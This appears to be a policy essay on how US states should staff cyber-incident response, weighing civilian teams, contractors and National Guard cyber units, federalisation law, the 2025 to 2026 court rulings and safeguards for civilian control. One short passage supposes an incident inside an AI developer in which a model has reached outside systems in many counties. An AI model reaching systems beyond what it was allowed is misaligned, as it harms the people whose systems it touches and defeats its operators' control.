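CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, has traditionally given states free vulnerability scans, regional advisers and help analysing attacks. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. According to California Governor Gavin Newsom, the Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would cut the agency by about another $707 million, or about 30% from earlier funding levels. The cut has not been enacted, and Newsom's office has a political reason to stress it. Even so, a state would be unwise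 to count on CISA sending a team to each of several counties.

The June executive order put the defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems first, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also promised states tools and guidance, but a short-staffed agency will probably protect federal networks before a county's.

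States would rely on federal cybersecurity plans for critical infrastructure sectors. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) says some of these plans have not been updated in more than a decade. Warner's bill would give CISA nine months to revise the plans for all 16 sectors and require it to assess threats such as AI-enhanced attacks.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a membership body run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, gave state and local governments monitoring, warnings and help with incidents at no direct cost for more than two decades. Federal funding ended in late 2025, and MS-ISAC has been moving to paid services. California buys a statewide membership that lets its local bodies join free and includes round-the-clock monitoring and forensic analysis, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials in other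 states should check that a membership has been paid for before they list MS-ISAC as a contact in a plan.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal AI testing centre inside NIST. Its staff test advanced models and work with the companies that build them, so they may know more about an unfamiliar agent than anyone in state government. Early access to models helps, and the June order asks developers to share certain new ones with the federal government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. But CAISI doesn't appear to run a response service for states, and testing a model is very different from rebuilding a dispatch centre. It would be most useful advising a state by phone on what to ask the developer.

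### What became of the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that NIST, including CAISI, work with industry to bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams. Under the plan, CISA would revise its response playbooks so that federal security chiefs consult AI officials, and a new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would share information about AI threats with infrastructure operators.

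Federal agencies have made the most progress on standards. NIST held its incident workshop in May 2026, and NIST, CISA and the NSA then published their voluntary guidance for developers. Neither the workshop nor the guidance provides a response team that a county can call. CISA doesn't seem to have published the revised playbooks, and there is no clear public sign that the information-sharing centre has opened.

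The June order may have replaced part of the plan because, as McDermott notes, it calls for an AI-cybersecurity clearinghouse. A clearinghouse could usefully warn 30 counties about the same flaw in one morning, but someone would still have to fix the flaw in each county.

### Should the whole service be civilian?

The best argument for a wholly civilian service is that preparing for incidents matters more than responding to them. Full-time staff can find weak passwords before an incident and will already know the county's technician when one happens. They can also build relationships with AI developers, which is hard for a part-time soldier to do on one weekend a month. The president can't mobilise them, their work raises no disputes over Title 32, and residents don't see soldiers in uniform.

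They could also start work much sooner. An AI-assisted attack may finish before Guard members leave home, so a state with money for only one improvement should probably hire people to monitor networks at night.

But a permanent service is expensive if it is staffed for the worst week of the year. Suppose it employs 20 responders at $150,000 each in salary and benefits, or $3 million a year. Sending the Guard to Saint Paul cost an estimated $140,000 to $210,000, so the state could pay for 14 to 21 such missions with the same money. Minnesota has had two cyber call-ups since July 2025. Because emergencies are this rare, a civilian service has to justify its cost by the attacks it prevents and the small incidents it handles.

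States would also struggle to fill the jobs, since they already say they are short of staff. *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that only 22% of state security chiefs surveyed in 2026 felt confident that they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022. This is a good reason to hire more civilians, but it also suggests that hiring them may take a long time.

One argument for using the Guard is that it already exists. Every state has at least a small cyber team, the federal government pays for most of its training, and the governor can send it to counties where contractors don't want to work. It has its own leaders and vehicles, and its members are used to working in shifts. The state also gets a few weeks of work from people whose technology-company salaries it could not come close to matching.

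A civilian reserve like Ohio's recruits similar people without the risk of losing them to federal duty. I think that is a fairly strong argument for reserves, but they take years to build, and Ohio's still depends on the adjutant general's department. The Guard's advantage is greatest in states that have neither a reserve nor a large response contract. As states expand their reserves and contracts, they should need the Guard less.

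None of this supports using the Guard instead of civilian staff. Most states would do better with a small full-time civilian team for monitoring and contact with developers, a contract for forensic work, and Guard or reserve members for repairs when several places need help. A state that already has the Guard should spend any new money first on the civilian team, because the Guard can't do that team's job.

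### Whom to call first

This allocation assumes a state with a technology agency, an incident response contract that counties can use, a small civilian reserve and 20 available Guard members. "First" means the source that starts work first. Officials should alert the other sources immediately.

| Incident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One county | The county's insurer and response contractor, or the state's contractor | The state technology agency and a few reserve members | The Guard, if repairs exceed what they can do |
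| 30 counties | The state technology agency | The Guard and the state's contractor together | The civilian reserve, universities and other states |
| Inside a developer | The developer's engineers, through the contact agreed beforehand | CAISI for technical advice, and the FBI if a crime is possible | The Guard, only for victims outside the company |

When an incident affects one county, the county should call the contractor first, because it needs an investigator more than extra staff. It should tell the technology agency within the same hour, so that the agency can check whether anyone else has the same problem. If the contractor finds 2,000 computers to clean, the Guard becomes good value. If an AI service has failed and nobody has broken in, the county should call the supplier before any of these.

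An incident affecting thirty counties is realistic. According to the Governor of California, federal officials warned in 2026 that a suspected Iran-linked operation had affected more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. The technology agency responds first because only a central body can warn everyone and prioritize the victims.

Suppose 12 of the 30 counties can recover with their own staff and contractors, eight need advice by phone, and ten need a team on site. The Guard can send four teams of four and hold four people back. The state's contractor takes three counties, including the one with the most confusing evidence. Three teams of four civilian reservists take the last three counties. University staff and the technology agency handle the eight calls for advice.

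The ten sites would wait much longer if any one of these sources were missing. With the Guard alone, six of them would have no team on the first day, or five if the Guard sent its last four people. A shared catalogue of teams would speed up the allocation. A federal review council recommended in May 2026 that emergency agencies build systems to track equipment and other resources across all levels of government, according to StateScoop. States could list cyber teams in those systems alongside generators and boats, with the number of people available that week.

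When an incident occurs inside an AI developer, the company's engineers have to contain it, and CAISI may be able to judge whether their explanation makes sense. Meanwhile, the state technology agency should ask which outside systems the model has reached. If it hasn't reached any, the Guard has nothing to repair and should not deploy. If it has reached systems in 30 counties, the state should start responding in those counties without waiting for the company to finish its investigation.

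## Keeping the response under civilian and state control

When a Guard team goes into a city hall or a hospital, "militarisation" can mean that soldiers take over work civilians should do, such as running the network or deciding which services to restore first. It can also mean that the president takes command of the soldiers. Either can happen without the other. A city could direct all of the team's work and still lose the team overnight to a federal order. Soldiers could also read residents' emails when they shouldn't, even while firmly under the governor's command.

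State active duty keeps the president out of the chain of command, but a valid federal order can take the unit from the governor at any time. State active duty also does not prevent soldiers from taking over civilian work, because a governor can misuse a unit too.

### How a governor can lose a team

Federalisation moves Guard members from the governor's command to the president's. Federal law allows it in several ways, and a governor's options depend on which one the president uses.

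| Legal route (all in Title 10) | When it applies | Can the governor refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary duty, section 12301(d) | A member agrees to serve | Yes |
| Presidential call-up, section 12304 | The president needs extra forces for a federal mission | No |
| Partial mobilisation, section 12302 | The president has declared a national emergency | No |
| Section 12406 | Invasion, rebellion, or a president who is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law | No, but the state can sue |
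| Insurrection Act, sections 251 to 253 | Insurrection, or serious obstruction of the law | No, but the state can sue |

According to PolicyRisk, one mobilisation law lets the president call up as many as 200,000 reservists for up to 365 days, and the other allows a partial mobilisation of up to a million for up to two years. Both limits are far above the size of the Guard's whole cyber force, so they would not protect any state's team from being called up.

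A state is also most likely to lose its cyber team through federal mobilisation, because the federal government trains and equips these units mainly for military missions. In the 1980s, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota objected to Guard training in Central America, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1990. Humpal notes that the decision lets the federal government train and deploy Guard units for national purposes without a governor's consent.

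A governor can also send away Guard members the state may need. The Atlantic Council's *National preparedness starts at the state level with governors* describes how West Virginia's governor sent a large part of the state's Guard to Washington, D.C., at President Trump's request, although West Virginia is one of the most flood-prone states. The article doesn't identify a rescue that the deployment delayed, so it is better evidence of the risk than of actual harm. But before agreeing to such a request, a governor should ask who would respond the next time a county needs help.

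### What the courts decided in 2025 and 2026

President Trump federalised part of the California National Guard in June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. Fortune (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965. California sued on 9 June, and three days later a district judge ordered the president to return the troops to Governor Newsom. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked that order the same day (JURIST, *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control*). A week later, three of the court's judges let the president keep control during the appeal (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025).

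The Supreme Court took up a similar dispute that autumn. Trump had federalised 300 Illinois Guard members in October, relying on the part of section 12406 that applies when the president is unable to execute the laws with the "regular forces". In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a majority concluded that this term probably means the military, rather than civilian agents such as immigration officers. To call up the Guard under this power, the president would therefore need to have legal authority to enforce the law with the regular military but be unable to do so. The vote was six to three, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. JURIST's *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026) reported that Trump then withdrew the Guard from all three cities.

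In Oregon, a district judge permanently barred the Portland deployment in November 2025. The administration asked to drop its appeal in February 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*), and the Ninth Circuit's chief judge agreed.

In the most recent major ruling, on 23 October 2026, a split Ninth Circuit panel upheld an order against the Los Angeles deployment in the California case (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). The court had refused to let the Justice Department drop the appeal (Moore, 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*). The panel found that the federalisation was likely illegal, that courts can review such decisions and that the president deserves only limited deference (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).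 Somin, a law professor who had criticised the court's earlier decision, notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier.

Another federal appeals court heard arguments in October about the deployment in Washington, D.C., according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026). It does not seem to have ruled yet. Its decision may have little bearing on governors' authority, since the city's mayor never commanded the Guard there.

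Governors have won legal victories, but a lawsuit would be a poor way to keep control of a cyber team in the middle of a response. California got its first order within three days and lost it within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) issued the next order to return the troops to the governor on 10 December, six months after they arrived in Los Angeles. By comparison, the Guard's whole mission in Saint Paul took 17 days.

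A partial win in court could be even worse for a state's hospitals or counties. In Illinois, an appeals court barred the deployment but let the troops stay under federal control, and the Supreme Court left that arrangement in place. Bloomberg Government's *Court Lifts Oregon Guard Ruling, but Deployment Ban Remains* reports a similar outcome in Oregon, where the attorney general said an order kept the Guard "under federal status" while preventing its deployment. That gave a governor who wanted troops off the streets most of what they sought, but it would not return a cyber team to a governor who needed one, and the team's 20 specialists would remain under federal control without working for either government.

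The rulings also concern section 12406, and a president could probably call a cyber team into federal service without it. Defending a military network is hardly "executing the laws", and an ordinary mobilisation requires no finding of rebellion or invasion. A president might call a foreign cyberattack an invasion, but no court seems to have considered that argument.

In the case over the federalisation of the National Guard in Illinois, the Supreme Court refused an emergency request at a preliminary stage and gave its view of what the law "likely" means. A press release from Governor Newsom's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), overstates this decision by saying the justices held that the federalisation was illegal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, added that the decision did not address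 the Insurrection Act.

The Insurrection Act lets a president federalise the Guard without a state's request in some circumstances, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act*. Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* argues that the president's other powers have broad triggers and that courts owe them significant deference. Croner (2026), in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*, expects that judges will have to decide what the Act's provisions mean, because Congress shows little interest in limiting the president. The 2025 and 2026 rulings therefore leave a president at least one way to federalise a state's Guard, although none of this makes it likely that a president would invoke the Act over a ransomware attack.

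### The proposal for faster transfers to Title 10

In May 2026 the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS) asked Congress to introduce a "National Guard Cyber Integration and Readiness Act", which would make it easier to move cyber units from Title 32 status to federal service under Title 10. NGAUS's *Cyber Readiness* argues that the current barriers keep members from important equipment, valuable training and federal missions.

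According to a draft resolution from Wisconsin, which NGAUS lists for fiscal 2027, military cyber operators must maintain a common set of qualifications, but some of the work that builds those skills is open only to people in Title 10 status. Guard members who can't do that work may fall behind active-duty colleagues, even though many know more from their civilian jobs. The resolution also warns that this hurts recruiting and retention.

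Governors have reason to take the argument seriously. Someone who has spent three months hunting foreign intruders on military networks will probably be better at finding one in a county's network. A state also gains if interesting federal work keeps people in the Guard who would otherwise leave.

But the same transfers would leave the state with fewer responders. By the earlier estimate, Minnesota's roster of 45 yields about 20 available responders in a widespread incident, after allowing for training, employers' needs and slow arrivals. If federal missions took eight of the 40 trained members and the other losses stayed in proportion, the state would have 16 responders, enough for four teams of four instead of five such teams. The loss would be worse if the federal government picked the most experienced people, who are likely to be the team leaders.

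The association says its plan would preserve "governor authority and state control" but doesn't explain how. As examples of the Guard's value at home, it cites missions for Saint Paul, the Maryland state government and Person County, North Carolina, where a 2020 attack disrupted phones, email and internet service. These examples don't help much, because none of the missions seems to have needed Title 10.

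Clearer rules might bring some of the benefits without the transfers, because Guard units can already support the Defense Department in work ranging from incident response to training, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The Pentagon could specify what commanders may do under Title 32 and keep Title 10 for missions that require it.

If Congress does pass a transfer bill, governors should ask for three conditions. The bill should keep the rule that volunteers need their governor's consent. It should require written notice, perhaps 30 days for planned missions, and let a governor call members back from training or routine work during a declared emergency. These conditions would protect a state from routine losses, but a president determined to mobilise the team could still do so under other laws.

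### Objections to using soldiers

**Residents' data** is probably the most concrete concern. A Guard member rebuilding a server may be able to read tax files, police reports or patients' records. Any responder, including a contractor, needs that access, and a written agreement with the server's owner can limit it. There seems to be no public case of a Guard cyber team misusing residents' data, but this is only mildly reassuring because few of these missions have produced a public report.

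Unlike contractors, Guard members could move from the governor's command to the president's while keeping the same passwords. The owner's consent should therefore lapse automatically when a member's status changes, and the member should keep access under the new commander only if the owner signs again.

An intrusion by an AI agent involves another set of private data, the AI developer's logs. These may include what customers typed, much of it unrelated to the incident. The state's technology agency should receive the logs and give Guard members only the times, addresses and account names they need.

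**Repair work could also turn into surveillance or policing.** Endpoint detection software, for example, can show what employees do on their computers. If Guard members install it, city staff should control the alerts and stored records.

The Posse Comitatus Act binds Guard members only when they are federalised, according to The Journalist's Resource. When they are on state active duty, the limits that protect residents have to come from state law and the mission's written tasks.

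In August 2025 the National Guard Bureau told every state to create a "quick reaction force" for civil disturbances, with standard training, equipment and deadlines. Humpal, an Air Force officer writing in a personal capacity, worries about the Guard's direction and argues that whatever a force trains for becomes its default job. Supporters of the new forces say common training helps a governor respond quickly to riots and other violence. Cyber specialists may never join these forces, but governors can reduce the risk Humpal describes by naming cyber response as one of the Guard's main state missions, as Humpal recommends.

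Cordero (2025), in *Better Positioning the National Guard for 21st-Century Engagements*, makes the related argument that using the Guard less for law enforcement would free people and money for work such as cybersecurity. The gain in people might be small, since most soldiers who do guard duty lack the skills to rebuild a server. The freed money and training time would be more useful.

If the Guard responds to every attack at the state's expense, a county may see little reason to hire its own staff or pay for backups. Refusing to help would punish residents for their officials' choices, so it is better to attach conditions to the help. The county could agree to fix its worst weaknesses by a set date and report publicly on whether it has done so.

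The evidence on dependence is mixed. Saint Paul's mayor proposed more money for cybersecurity after the attack, and Texas has built a permanent civilian agency since 2019. But the small Texas city where Dzimiela worked still had no reliable backup when the Guard left, and Winona County needed help with a second attack less than three months after its first. None of these cases shows that the prospect of Guard help made anyone spend less, and a county that can't afford a technician may have had trouble even without that prospect.

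**Trust** is the hardest to judge. People who watched troops face protesters may not want soldiers in their city's offices, whatever their task. The Atlantic Council article argues that trust suffers when a state's Guard is away during a disaster. Humpal calls the Guard one of the country's most trusted institutions. Neither gives survey figures, and nobody seems to have asked residents about Guard cyber teams.

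Saint Paul offers a little evidence of how the public reacts to Guard cyber teams. The city asked for its team seven weeks after troops went into Los Angeles, yet the main public complaint was about secrecy. It helped that the job was easy to explain. Lieutenant Colonel Morgan told the Minnesota Star Tribune that cyber forces don't bring "any sort of weapon aside from their brain". People might react very differently in a city where armed Guard members had recently been on patrol. A state could gauge its residents' views by adding two or three questions to a survey it already runs.

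### Seven safeguards, tested on Saint Paul and Texas

A council member or reporter should be able to check each of these safeguards without technical knowledge, because documents and dates are easier to verify than promises to respect civilian control.

| Safeguard | What to ask for | Saint Paul, 2025 | Texas, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian lead agency | The name of the civilian in charge | Yes: the city's technology director | Yes: the state's technology agency |
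| Written tasks | A list that the owner and the Guard both signed | Partly: the city published the team's work afterwards | Partly: the operations centre assigned and tracked tasks |
| The owner's consent | A signed form that lapses if the team's status changes | Partly: the mayor asked for help, but no access form is public | Unclear: no forms from the 23 sites seem to be public |
| Unarmed technical staff | An order that bars weapons and police work | Yes on weapons, according to Morgan | Unclear: the accounts describe only technical work |
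| Limits on keeping data | A list of copies, with a deletion date for each | Unclear | Unclear |
| An end date | A date after which the mission needs renewal | Unclear: the team left on its 17th day | Unclear: the teams stood down after eight days |
| A public report | An account of tasks, costs, results and mistakes | Partly: a daily record, but no independent evaluation | Partly: testimony and an award entry |

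Both responses did well on civilian leadership, which matters most for keeping soldiers out of civilian decisions. They did much worse on public documentation. The agencies may have signed good agreements without publishing them, but residents had no way to know.

The Texas response also came closer to police work than the Saint Paul response did, because Dzimiela's team tried to copy a computer's memory for the FBI. This was probably lawful and may have helped the investigation, but it took time away from repairs. A city that has asked for help with its servers should know if the people repairing them are also collecting evidence. The written tasks should therefore include any evidence collection, and police or FBI staff should do it if they are available.

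Most of these safeguards would cost almost nothing. A state can write the consent form and task list in advance, and the city can post a one-page notice on its website listing who is helping, what they can access and when the mission ends. A 14-day limit with a simple renewal would require someone to justify a longer stay, but a team wouldn't have to leave halfway through a job. The public report can leave out passwords and unfixed weaknesses. If a criminal investigation delays the report, the state can first publish the costs, dates and number of Guard members.

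The safeguards offer much less protection against federalisation, because a president can mobilise Guard members without the city's permission. However, the city would still learn when its team had changed commanders and could close the members' accounts.

### When a governor and Washington want the same team

Suppose a foreign group uses AI to attack five hospitals in one state. The governor puts 20 Guard members on state active duty, four to each hospital, and expects each job to take ten days, for a total of 200 person-days. After four days, the Defense Department orders 12 of them into federal service because the same group is attacking military networks.

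Washington's request could be reasonable. As Dugas points out, a serious cyber incident in one state can affect other states and the federal government. Stopping the attackers might protect more hospitals than the 12 could repair. But patients in the five hospitals need working systems now, and the governor is the official responsible for getting them help.

The governor's lawyers should first find out which law the order relies on. If it only invites volunteers, the governor can refuse consent. If the president has used one of the mobilisation laws, the governor has no veto and needs to negotiate. If the order relies on section 12406, the state has good arguments for a lawsuit, but it should still prepare to do without the 12 because a court may take months to order their return.

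While the lawyers read the order, the adjutant general should ask the National Guard Bureau what skills Washington needs. Hunting for intruders on a military network and rebuilding a hospital's computers are different jobs. Perhaps five of the 12 are the right people for the federal mission, and members who are not working at the hospitals could fill some of the other places. The adjutant general can also ask for a delay, which would help a great deal:

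| What happens to the 12 | When the last hospital is finished |
|---|---|
| They stay | Day 10 |
| They leave after day 4 and nobody replaces them | Day 19 |
| They leave after day 7 and nobody replaces them | Day 15 |
| They leave after day 4 and 12 contractors replace them | Day 10, for $252,000 in contractors' fees |

These figures assume that people can move freely between hospitals and that contractors work as fast as the Guard and charge the earlier rate of $3,500 a day. In practice, the contractors would spend a day or so learning the networks. Even so, a three-day delay means the work finishes four days sooner, because 12 people get a lot done in that time.

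A fair compromise might let the specialists who hunt for intruders leave at once and the others leave on day 7. The federal government has a strong claim to those specialists if military systems are in immediate danger, but a much weaker claim to someone who is halfway through restoring an intensive care unit and whose federal job is a routine rotation. The adjutant general and the Bureau could agree on such priorities before any incident, although the agreement wouldn't bind the president.

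If the 12 have to leave on day 4, the eight who remain can fully staff only two hospitals. The state's health officials, not the Guard, should choose which two, starting with any that are turning ambulances away. The technology agency can send contractors and civilian reservists to the other three and ask a neighbouring state's analysts to read logs remotely.

Each departing member should spend their last few hours writing down unfinished work and explaining it to a replacement. The hospital should then disable that member's accounts the same day. The federal government might instead federalise the 12 members and leave them where they are, which would let the repairs continue. But the hospitals would then have federal troops in their networks and would need to decide whether to sign a new consent form.
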